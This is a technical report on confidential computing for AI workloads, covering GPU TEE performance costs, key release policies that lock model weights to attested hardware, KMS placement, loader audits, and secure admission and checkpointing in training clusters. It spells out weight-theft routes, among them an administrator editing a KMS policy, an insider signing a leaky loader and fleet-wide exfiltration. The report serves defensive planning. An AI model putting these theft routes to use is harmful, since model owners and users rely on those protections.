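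They also found a slowdown that Yin and Wang do not emphasise. Each command from the CPU to run a small program on the GPU takes about 16 microseconds when encrypted, instead of 3.5, and generating one round of tokens can involve about 180 such commands. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made a round take 2.4 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software recorded all the commands in advance and launched them as one unit.

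Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. With it on, Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink bandwidth 10–18% below normal, and a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt, so the slowdown depends on how much of the work is prompt processing. The eight-GPU system lost 14.4% of its throughput with answers of 256 tokens, but only a few per cent with answers of 2,048 tokens. In training, GPUs exchange a lot of data at every step. The researchers found that training with 8-bit numbers slowed by 24%, because faster arithmetic left communication as a larger share of each step.

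Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a server is slow. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and precise GPU timers in this mode because both could leak information about protected data.

### Letting the GPU into the VM's memory

Much of the overhead in transfers between CPU and GPU comes from the staging buffer. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is a standard for removing that buffer. The CPU's security software uses SPDM to check a device's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the device, the hardware encrypts the PCIe link to it, and the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

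TDISP is faster than a staging buffer but requires the VM to trust the GPU more. With a staging buffer, a compromised GPU can read only what the VM sends to it. A GPU admitted through TDISP can reach the VM's private memory, so the VM should accept it only after fully checking its report.

The CPU, device and operating system must all support the standard. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used only staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Asad and Grunseid's B200 system didn't support TDISP either.

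The lack of TDISP also affects links between servers. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly, which saves time when many machines work together. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, the direct route could work inside the protected system.

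### Accelerators that don't trust the host

NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential VM as much as on the GPU. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can read weights before the VM encrypts them for the GPU. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative for Huawei's Ascend chips in which the accelerator is the only trusted hardware, so the host needs no TEE.

The model owner and the data owner each check the accelerator's attestation and set up their own encrypted channel to it. They send everything over these channels, so the host relays only encrypted data. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it is about to use. It encrypts the results before restoring that access.

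The host still sends the accelerator its list of tasks, so a malicious host could add one, such as "copy this memory to the host". The accelerator therefore checks the whole list before running the model, a step the researchers call task attestation.

They built this on an Ascend 910A by changing its firmware. Inference slowed by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for one with 8 billion. The group's later paper, *GUARDAIN* by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, also tests training, which slowed by 0.16% for a small language model.

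These overheads are much lower than NVIDIA's, but the tests were much easier. The 910A has 32 GB of memory, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Commercial providers run far larger models across many chips and serve many users at once. The design allows only one tenant per chip and does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Because the host is untrusted, it cannot process unencrypted prompts, for instance to filter or batch them, as a confidential VM can in NVIDIA's design. That work has to happen on the accelerator or on the data owner's own machine.

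Dhar and colleagues found only two earlier designs that trusted the accelerator alone. One used programmable chips. The other, for Graphcore's AI processor, needed substantial hardware changes and a special compiler that packaged the whole model in advance, so developers couldn't work with it interactively.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and OpenAI chips

AI companies increasingly use several kinds of accelerator. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Google's TPUs. A provider gains little by protecting its weights on NVIDIA hardware if it also loads them onto a chip without comparable protection.

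Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 compared the options in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Google can still protect TPUs with its own servers' security chips and internal controls, but the customer then has to trust Google. For AWS's Trainium, the Nitro attestation document covers the VM but doesn't contain a report signed by the Trainium chip about its own firmware.

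Buyers can easily confuse the protections of AMD's CPUs with those of its GPUs. SEV-SNP and SEV-TIO are CPU features, and a GPU still needs its own key, signed measurements and support for TDISP. A company considering AMD GPUs should therefore ask for a sample GPU report and the certificate chain behind it.

OpenAI (2026) announced its own chip, Jalapeño, and gave details of its speed, power use and development time, but did not mention a device key, attestation or encrypted links. The chip may well have these features, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement. OpenAI also promised a technical report on the chip's performance.

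## Releasing model weights only to machines that pass

A passing attestation report from a CPU or GPU protects the weights only if the provider makes access to them depend on it. Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic described a way to do this in their June 2025 reference design. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the key management service (KMS) gives the decryption key only to a server whose attestation report it has verified.

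### The loader and the key exchange

The program inside the TEE is a loader that decrypts a model, loads it and runs it on users' inputs. The loader is generic, so one version can serve many models. It contains no secrets, because it isn't encrypted and anyone who controls the host can disassemble it. Other programs on the host start the loader, fetch files for it and relay its network traffic.

Like any attested server, the loader requests the decryption key by putting a temporary public key in its attestation report. The KMS checks the report and encrypts its reply with that public key. The host handles every message but never sees the decryption key unencrypted. This protection fails if the KMS accepts a loader running in debug mode, because the host's operator could then read the key from the loader's memory.

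Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a variant that the company was exploring for its own servers. Most of the inference software changes often, so Anthropic would leave it outside the trusted part of the system. A small loader in a separate virtual machine would appear to that software as an accelerator. The loader would run only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it, so the KMS would not need a new reference value for each program. But the loader's measurement would no longer identify the program that handles the weights, so a thief with the build server's signing key could run any program on the weights. Anthropic also said it would keep relying on its cloud companies for physical security and for the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were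 not yet well established.

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a similar exchange as an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for developers whose models run on customers' machines. OPAQUE ran it on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. The public test suite has 91 checks of the logic, but Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that they use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. Developers who pass all 91 therefore still have to test the hardware.

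### One data key, one wrapping key, many servers

Suppose a model takes up 1 TB and runs on 500 servers. The provider encrypts the weights once, with a random 32-byte data key. The KMS then encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, which stays in the KMS. The result is a wrapped key of about 40 bytes, which the provider can store next to the weights because it is useless without the wrapping key. This is called envelope encryption.

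All 500 servers download the same 1 TB file and the same wrapped data key. Each server sends the wrapped key to the KMS with its report. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it separately to each server's temporary public key. So the KMS never processes the 1 TB file, and no server holds the wrapping key.

The provider can replace the wrapping key by re-wrapping the 32-byte data key, but to replace the data key it has to re-encrypt the 1 TB of weights and send the new file to every server. One wrapping key can also cover many data keys. NVIDIA's *Control Plane Operations* describes a single master key that wraps a separate key for each group of customer secrets. But a thief who gets the master key can unwrap all of those keys, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key.

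AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can safely encrypt at most about 64 GiB in one operation, so a 1 TB model must be split into at least 15 pieces. Smaller blocks are more practical. AES-GCM attaches a tag to each block, which the loader can use to detect alterations as it decrypts. Hashing the whole file separately is slow. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a time of several minutes for a 100 GB model on a CPU, and a 1 TB model would take about ten times as long.

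### What the release policy has to name

The KMS applies a release policy, a list of conditions that a report must meet. Microsoft's sample policy for Azure requires the machine to be an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM and to comply with Azure's rules for such VMs. Neither condition identifies the software. The sample also restricts the key to a named VM through an ordinary access permission, but an intruder who controlled that VM could replace the software and still meet both conditions. A provider protecting weights would have to add conditions that identify its loader.

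The verifier's result in this system is valid for eight hours. If the provider discovers a flaw in a server's firmware at noon, the server could still use a result from 11 a.m. to get the key that evening unless someone changes the release policy or the VM's permission. A provider also can't use its own verifier, because the key vault accepts results only from Microsoft's attestation service, according to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*.

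Old loaders have to come off the approved list, just like old firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call an attack through a retired, flawed loader "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve the values for the previous image when they update, so they can roll back. Keeping them is reasonable for a few days after a routine update, but not after a security fix.

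### Where to keep the KMS

| Location | Main advantage | Who could get around the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's KMS, in the model owner's account | Can already check that cloud's reports | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over an administrator's account |
| Model owner's own machine | The cloud company can't change the policy | The owner's administrators, or someone who exploits a bug in the KMS |
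| Inside a TEE | The wrapping key never leaves protected hardware | Someone who breaks the TEE or can approve new KMS code |

The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but it allows an attack that involves no hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a model owner's administrator account on AWS. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which KMS key protects them. The key's policy allows only an attested server to decrypt, but the administrator can edit the policy. So the intruder adds a line that allows their own account to decrypt the weights, and does so. The TEE, the chip's keys and the measurements all work correctly, but they don't stop the attack because the intruder never has to produce an attestation report.

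The owner can make this harder by keeping the key in a separate account with different administrators, requiring two people to approve any policy change, and sending an alert whenever a policy changes. Microsoft's *az keyvault key* lists an option to make a release policy immutable when creating the key, though the policy in Microsoft's sample is not immutable. If an immutable policy names one exact loader, the owner needs a new key for each new version of the loader and has to wrap the data key again, which is a small job but must be done in a trusted place.

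Azure's two key stores also differ in whether they trust Azure Resource Manager, the general system through which administrators create and change cloud resources. The ordinary Key Vault does. Microsoft's *Allow key management operations through Azure Resource Manager* explains that the more expensive Managed HSM does not, unless an administrator turns this on. With Managed HSM's default setting, an intruder with general control of the Azure account therefore has one more barrier to get past.

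None of these settings protects against the cloud company, which runs the KMS. Owners who don't trust the company can run a KMS on their own machine. In October 2026 CoreWeave announced a service that lets customers encrypt stored data with keys from their own HSM, their own key-management software or another cloud's KMS. Owners who run their own KMS have to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys, and write or buy software that checks reports correctly. A bug in that software's signature check could let an intruder get the key with a forged report.

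This option removes the cloud administrator's ability to edit the policy. But someone still administers the owner's machine, and an intruder with that person's password could change the policy there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong.

It also matters who owns the machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* covers models that run in a customer's own data centre, with the keys and the policy held in a KMS on the premises. If the customer's staff administer that KMS, the customer could release the key to itself. NVIDIA's design assigns key release to a separate "key-release authority", and the companies have to decide who that is before the model developer hands anything over.

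Running the KMS inside a TEE leaves the fewest people able to get the wrapping key. The key is generated in protected memory and never leaves it, and the policy can be part of the measured code, so that changing the policy changes the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this option. It is also the hardest to run. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when the machine restarts. The owner can keep one machine always on, but a power cut would then make the encrypted weights unreadable. To guard against this, several machines in different places could pass the key to one another after checking each other's attestation reports. Someone still has to decide how new versions of the KMS are approved, because whoever can approve one can get the key.

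### HSMs, logs and keys kept offline

If a key management service (KMS) runs outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware security module (HSM) can hold its wrapping key. The stack in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* is open-source except for the key vault, for which NVIDIA requires a hardware-backed product.

The HSM prevents theft of the key but not misuse of it, as with the signing keys in a chip factory. In many systems, ordinary software checks the attestation report and then sends the HSM a request to unwrap the data key. An intruder who takes over that software can skip the check and send the request. The HSM will unwrap the data key, giving the intruder the weights.

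Azure's version exports the HSM's key to the VM, encrypted to a temporary key that the VM's virtual TPM holds, instead of unwrapping the data key inside the HSM. If the exported key wraps the data keys for ten models, an intruder inside one VM could unwrap all ten. Owners should therefore create a separate exportable key for each model.

The KMS should log every release and every refusal. For refusals, NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the key's ID, the policy version and the requester's identity as details to record. The log is most useful if the provider compares it with another record. If the scheduling system started 500 servers on Monday and the KMS released the key 501 times, someone needs to investigate the extra release. The policy-edit attack would appear as two entries, a policy change and a release to an unknown account, provided the intruder couldn't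 delete them. The log should therefore go to a system that the KMS administrators don't control.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. While it is offline, an intruder with a stolen administrator password can't log in to it. Servers that are already running are unaffected because, as NVIDIA notes, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. However, a server that crashes can't reload its model until the KMS is back online, so this suits a model with a few stable servers much better than one whose fleet changes size every hour.

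Because the check happens only once, a server keeps the weights it has already decrypted even if the provider later stops trusting it and tells the KMS to refuse it. The provider also has to shut the server down.

### Checking the loader

The loader can read both the weights and the users' prompts, so the model owner wants to know that it doesn't leak weights, and the user and the cloud company want to know that it doesn't leak prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that all of them must be able to audit the source code, whether it is shared among them or public. Similarly, in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the model provider checks the TEE's report before sending the key, and the user checks it before sending data.

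NVIDIA's less demanding *Trust & Threat Model* says that companies can usually agree on signed files, measurements and network rules without reading each other's source code, and it reserves source review for high-assurance cases. In NVIDIA's design, the model provider builds the whole VM image, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against a malicious image. This arrangement protects the weights well, but users who can't inspect the image have to trust the model provider with their prompts.

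An audit of the source leaves open whether the compiled program matches it. There are three ways to settle that.

With a reproducible build, each party can compile the loader and compare the results. Compiling the code, assembling the container and packaging it for the TEE must all be repeatable, down to the timestamps in the files. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its developer kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. However, two builders who download the same corrupted compiler will produce the same back door, so they should get their tools separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that a set-up for Intel's enclaves fetched its build tools over an unencrypted connection.

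If the build isn't reproducible, an auditor can compare the compiled program with the source using analysis tools such as BinDiff. Deciding whether each difference is harmless takes expert judgement, and a small deliberate flaw could look like an effect of the compiler. The auditor also has to repeat the comparison for each release, so it suits a small loader that rarely changes better than a full inference server.

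The parties can also let an outside organisation or open-source project build the loader and vouch for it. This option is the least work for the parties but requires them to trust the builder. The builder should support its assurance with one of the other two methods, and the parties should confirm that someone did the check.

A reproducible build is the best of these methods where possible, because nobody has to trust a particular builder. It doesn't help much with closed-source parts, such as NVIDIA's GPU libraries, because the parties can confirm only that they have the same file. All of the methods are easier with fewer components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries that the loader needs.

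### Theft when every check passes

An intruder who exploits **a bug in the approved code** can read the weights inside the TEE while the server's reports stay valid. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) and NVIDIA both exclude such flaws from what the technology protects against. Attackers already exploit flaws in AI software to look for model files. In July 2026 an attacker relying on an AI agent broke into a server through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications and encrypted the models stored there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. The malware could only destroy the files, but an intruder with that much access could have copied them.

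The main defences are a small loader, quick patches and a limit on outgoing data. Anthropic has suggested adding such a limit at the loader. With a limit of 1 MB per second, copying a 1 TB model out of one server takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. But if an intruder exploits the same bug on every server in a fleet of 500, each server can send a different part of the model, and the copying takes about 33 minutes. The provider therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as for each server.

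An intruder can also get around the limit by sending out the data key, which is only 32 bytes long and fits in a single message. Anyone with the key can decrypt any copy of the encrypted file. The loader should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and the provider should guard the encrypted file almost as carefully as the unencrypted weights.

The encrypted weights file also needs guarding because a thief could keep a copy and decrypt it later. ProtoThema reports concern that foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A thief who has the encrypted weights and a recording of a server's exchange with the KMS could recover the data key once a quantum computer can break the exchange's encryption. Changing the data key afterwards would not protect the stolen copy. Post-quantum encryption between the loader and the KMS would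 prevent this attack, if that encryption proves secure.

An insider with the right permissions can add code that leaks weights, sign the new loader and put its measurement on the approved list. Every later attestation report will then be genuine, even though the loader is malicious. The provider can require several reviewers and make sure that no one person holds all the permissions needed to write the code, approve its measurement and administer the KMS. Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by independent parties, who would check the code themselves. For example, the owner could split the data key into two random-looking halves that the loader has to combine, and give one to an outside auditor's server. An insider would then have to deceive the auditor too. The auditor's server would have to be as reliable as the owner's, since the model can't load without it.

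The reference design protects weights only while a model is serving users. Training usually leaves unencrypted weights in storage, and researchers make more copies for experiments. The law firm Hogan Lovells includes unmonitored extra copies in its summary of RAND's categories of attack. An intruder who finds an unencrypted copy can use it without a key from the KMS.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the unencrypted copy of the weights once the encrypted one is ready. (The alternative is to train inside a TEE from the start.) The owner then depends completely on its keys, so it needs a backup of the wrapping key that only several people together can restore. For research, a provider can keep a register of every copy, delete those that nobody uses, and let researchers run experiments through a controlled service instead of giving them the weights. Most of this is ordinary security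 work, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against criminals and insiders.

A customer can send a model millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The customer doesn't get the weights but may end up with a model that can do much of what the original can. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was looking into whether Chinese companies had distilled leading American models. Experts disagree about how much those companies depend on distillation, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*.

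Attestation doesn't help against distillation, because the outputs come from a server that is working as intended. Providers can verify who their customers are, limit how many queries each account can make, and look for accounts whose queries resemble a training set. Confidential computing can make the last measure harder. If users encrypt their prompts so that only the loader can read them, the provider's staff can't search them for suspicious patterns. Any such detection then has to run inside the TEE, which puts more code next to the weights and creates more places for a bug.

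## Admitting machines to a training run and recording what ran

An inference server can load its weights and then work almost alone, so a provider can remove it without disturbing the others. A large training run is a single job spread over thousands of GPUs, which process different data and combine their results after every step so that each copy of the model changes in the same way. One failed GPU can therefore stop all the others, and one malicious machine can corrupt the whole model.

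The weights also keep changing during training, so the provider can't encrypt them once and distribute the file. The job regularly saves a checkpoint, which holds everything it needs to resume training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training step at Meta takes about 20 seconds and that GPUs write their state to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. At that rate, a 54-day run saves more than 2,300 checkpoints, and a thief needs only one of the later checkpoints.

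### Checking each machine and giving it a job identity

Many clusters already have a feature called admission control, which checks programs rather than machines. For example, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes admission policies that limit a container's privileges and network access.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a way to form a cluster from machines that recognise one another. The job's owner declares which machines may exchange data. Each machine looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, creates a session key and sends it to them encrypted. Nobody has deployed the proposal, but it fits well with the attestation checks that providers already have. A combined procedure could run like this:

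1. The provider creates a record for the job, which lists the approved software measurements and the registered servers that may take part.
2. Each server creates a key pair and sends the public key with reports from its CPU and GPUs. The verifier checks the reports and confirms that these GPUs belong to this server.
3. The job's certificate authority signs a certificate that names the job and the server and expires after 24 hours.
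4. Servers accept connections only from machines with a certificate for the same job, and exchange session keys over those connections.
5. The KMS releases checkpoint keys only to servers with a current certificate for that job.

In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each sender uses one session key for all its partners, which saves work in a large cluster. But an intruder who takes over one machine then has the keys of every machine that sends to it, and can read or forge the messages those machines send to others. The intruder still has those keys after the machine's certificate is revoked, so if the provider removes a machine because of a suspected break-in, the remaining machines need new session keys.

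Attestation also can't show that a GPU calculates correctly. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs, of which 37 involved numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Meta traced all 37 to seven servers. To find such machines, it runs the same training steps several times on one server, with randomness turned off, and compares the resulting checkpoints. An admission service could require this test and store the result with the server's hardware identity, so that a faulty server can't be readmitted under a new name.

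### Encrypting checkpoints to the job

The provider can use envelope encryption here too, with a new data key for each checkpoint and one wrapping key for the job. AES-GCM needs a different nonce for every piece of data it encrypts under one key, and Petrie and Aarne warn that reusing a nonce even once can let an attacker work out secret key material. A new data key for each save avoids this risk. If the software instead used one data key for every checkpoint and derived the nonce from the step number, a job that crashed after saving step 5,100 and resumed from step 5,000 would save step 5,100 again with slightly different contents but the same key and nonce.

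Encrypting a checkpoint takes little time. A checkpoint commonly stores each weight along with two running averages that the training software uses to adjust it. At 4 bytes per number, that comes to 12 TB for a model with a trillion weights. In Meta's design, the cluster holds 10–20 complete copies of the model, called replicas, and only one of them writes the checkpoint. If that replica has 128 servers, each encrypts about 94 GB. Asad and Grunseid give a limit of 13.9 GB/s for AES-GCM on one CPU core. At that speed, one core per server would finish in about seven seconds.

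Encryption doesn't stop someone who controls the storage from replacing the latest checkpoint with an older, genuine one. The job's record should therefore include each checkpoint's step number and hash, and the storage administrators should not be able to edit that record. Researchers who test a checkpoint should get only that checkpoint's data key, and only on a server that has passed its own check.

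### Replacing failed machines

Meta's Llama 3 405B training run is the usual reference for how often machines fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, 78% of them from hardware failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports the same count. That is about eight interruptions a day, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day with eight GPUs per server.

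Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate for the newer job on 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day. For 100,000 GPUs, they give one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. At the lower rate, there would be about 29. Neither figure is a safe basis for estimating the failure rate of a cluster of another size.

Suppose the admission check wrongly rejects 0.1% of healthy GPUs. On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, this has very different effects depending on when the provider runs the check:

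| When GPUs are checked | GPUs checked | Expected false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| At job start | 16,384 | 16 |
| When one server joins as a replacement | 8 | 0.008 |
| Replacements only, eight a day | 64 a day | 0.06 a day |
| Every GPU at each of eight restarts a day | 131,072 a day | 131 a day |
| Every GPU once a day, to renew certificates | 16,384 a day | 16 a day |

If the errors are independent, the chance that all the GPUs pass at job start is about one in 13 million, so a job that waits for a perfect result will almost never start. The provider can prepare 32 spare servers, since the 16 rejections will usually affect 16 different servers. If the cause was temporary, such as a lost connection, an immediate second check would leave a false rejection in only about one job start in 61. But a second check doesn't help if the verifier lacks the reference value for a new firmware version,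 in which case it can reject every server at once.

If each rejection stopped the job, daily certificate renewal would cause twice as many interruptions as real failures do. Servers should therefore renew their certificates several hours before they expire, so that staff have time to investigate a rejection while training continues. After a failure, only the replacement needs a full check.

The check doesn't have to delay recovery. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) took about a second to produce reports from an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100, whereas restarting a whole job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes (Salpekar et al.). A provider that keeps standby GPUs ready, as Meta does, can check them before it needs them. NVIDIA (2025) advises operators to keep the GPU driver loaded. Unloading it destroys the keys it shares with the GPU, which must then reset and erase itself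 before the two can establish new ones.

A replacement also has to get the current weights. In Meta's newer design, the other replicas keep training while the damaged one restarts, which cuts the stall from 10 minutes to three. The restarted replica then copies the model from a healthy one over HTTP, which doesn't encrypt data by itself. This transfer uses a different route from the main training traffic, so a provider that encrypts only the training traffic would expose the whole model.

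At the start of each step, each of Meta's replicas reports its step number to a shared service. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy, and the others copy their weights. An attacker whose machine could report a false, higher number could therefore make healthy replicas replace their weights with the attacker's. The service should accept only reports signed with a job identity, which keeps outsiders away but doesn't stop an intruder who controls an admitted server.

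### What confidential mode costs in training

GPUs commonly combine their results by passing partial sums around a ring, which takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds for *n* GPUs. If the links are encrypted, each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives in every round, for a total of 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that running four GPUs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. Training software sends results in many small pieces so that it can keep calculating while it sends them. GPT-2-XL needed 142 such exchanges per step, and each GPU performed 12 cryptographic operations per exchange, or 1,704 per step. Sending fewer, larger pieces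 reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times.

Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption with their own GPU programs, because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for several confidential GPUs in one VM. They compared their emulation with a real H100, but a single GPU couldn't test the links between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one example per GPU in each step, so there was little computation to offset the cost of communication. Tests on real multi-GPU hardware have since found much smaller slowdowns:

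| Measured by | Hardware | Training | Time per step, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 16-bit numbers, two models | 1.11–1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 times |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 times |
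| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 times |

The newer figures come from *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services, and they made one run per setting. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, slows down more because each step has less computation but almost as much coordination.

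The two teams disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But the H200 doesn't encrypt its NVLink traffic, and training on it still slowed down considerably. Verma and Drean found that small exchanges between GPUs took about 10 microseconds longer on both generations, and they suspect set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware. Given their evidence, encryption alone probably doesn't explain the slowdown, though the teams also used different training software. At Asad and Grunseid's 13% slowdown, a 54-day run would take a week longer, and at Verma and Drean's 27%, about two weeks longer. Both estimates assume that the connections between servers add no further delay.

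### The network between servers

That assumption is almost certainly too optimistic. Confidential mode doesn't encrypt traffic between servers, so the training software or the network cards have to do that. Otherwise, someone who taps a cable can collect gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) and, in many set-ups, parts of the weights. Even with encryption, they could still see which servers communicate, when and how much.

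Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and a network card, so traffic between servers must pass through their CPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between a GPU and its CPU, about a tenth of the 100 GB/s that Petrie and Aarne give as the capacity of a current network card. Adding threads didn't help because only about one core encrypts for each GPU at a time.

A rough calculation suggests that losing bandwidth would slow training more within a replica than between replicas. Suppose a model with 405 billion weights trains on 16 replicas of 1,024 GPUs each, with 2-byte gradients. Each GPU holds about 0.8 GB of gradients and sends about 1.5 GB to combine them with the other replicas' gradients. At 10 GB/s this takes 0.15 seconds in each direction, which is tolerable in a 20-second step. But each replica spans 128 servers, and its GPUs exchange data many times within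 a step, so a tenfold loss of bandwidth between those servers could slow training severely. None of these teams measured confidential training on more than one server. Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the CPU to become the main bottleneck.

Larger confidential systems only reduce the problem. A Vera Rubin rack protects just 72 GPUs as one system, so a job with 16,384 GPUs would need 228 racks and a protected network between them. A provider that can't accept the slowdown could train without confidential mode. It could still use TPM reports to decide which servers to admit, encrypt traffic in the network cards and encrypt checkpoints, but an intruder who took over a running server could read the weights in its memory.

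### Tying a model to its data, code and hardware

The admission service's records show which machines took part in a job. A regulator or customer may also want evidence of how the developer made the model, for instance which data it used. The simplest form of this evidence combines hashes of the inputs and outputs with a report on the software that ran.

AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, uses a TPM to record what ran. The cloud company vouches for the TPM's key, so users have to trust that company. They also have to trust that nobody took over the machine during training, because an intruder could record the hash of a different model. The proof's figure for the amount of computing comes from the training software's own report. Mithril Security describes the design for one training machine and gives no test results for large models. AICert also has users compare some input files by SHA-1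 hash. Researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a dishonest data supplier could make such a pair, have one file audited and provide the other for training.

PAL\*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) runs training in a confidential VM with a confidential GPU, so users don't have to trust the cloud company's administrators. Its signed report covers the training program, data, settings and resulting model, and includes the GPU's own report.

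The data was the hard part because it may be too large for protected memory. The VM then reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and someone who controls the disk could change a record after the VM had hashed the whole file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime. For example, three records with hashes 3, 5 and 7 give 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The order in which the VM reads the records doesn't affect the result, but changing the first hash to 4 gives 140 and a remainder of 8. Each hash also covers the record's position in the file, so swapping two records changes the result.

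PAL\*M added 24 minutes to a 401-minute run that trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on one H100. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took about 1% longer. Preparing data took 60% longer, because hashing each record took over half as long as processing it. (Chantasantitam and colleagues give 38%, because they divide the extra time by the longer total.) They also checked the protocol with a formal verification tool. PAL\*M still relies on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and its threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels. A verifier who sees only a dataset's hash also needs someone trustworthy to say what the dataset contains. The paper leaves proofs for training on many machines to future work, so nobody has shown that the method works for a job whose servers change eight times a day.

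Petrie and Aarne consider ways to record what a whole cluster ran. In one proposal, hardware hashes each accelerator's memory at random moments and stores the hashes. An auditor later receives the full snapshots, along with the code and data that should produce each one from the last, and can check whether the stated training explains the changes. The developer must reveal a lot, and skilled engineers may need a long time to rule out a disguised workload.

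Another proposal counts the operations used to produce a model. Each message between accelerators includes a separate count for every accelerator that contributed, and the receiver keeps the highest count it has seen for each. This avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. A then has counts of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the list of counts would take up about 30 MB for a million accelerators.

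A developer could still hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as "data". The proposal would require an auditor to approve large inputs, or impose a delay before the cluster could use them. If each job were limited to 10^26 operations and each restart delayed by three months, reaching 10^27 operations would take ten jobs and nine restarts, and therefore at least 27 months.

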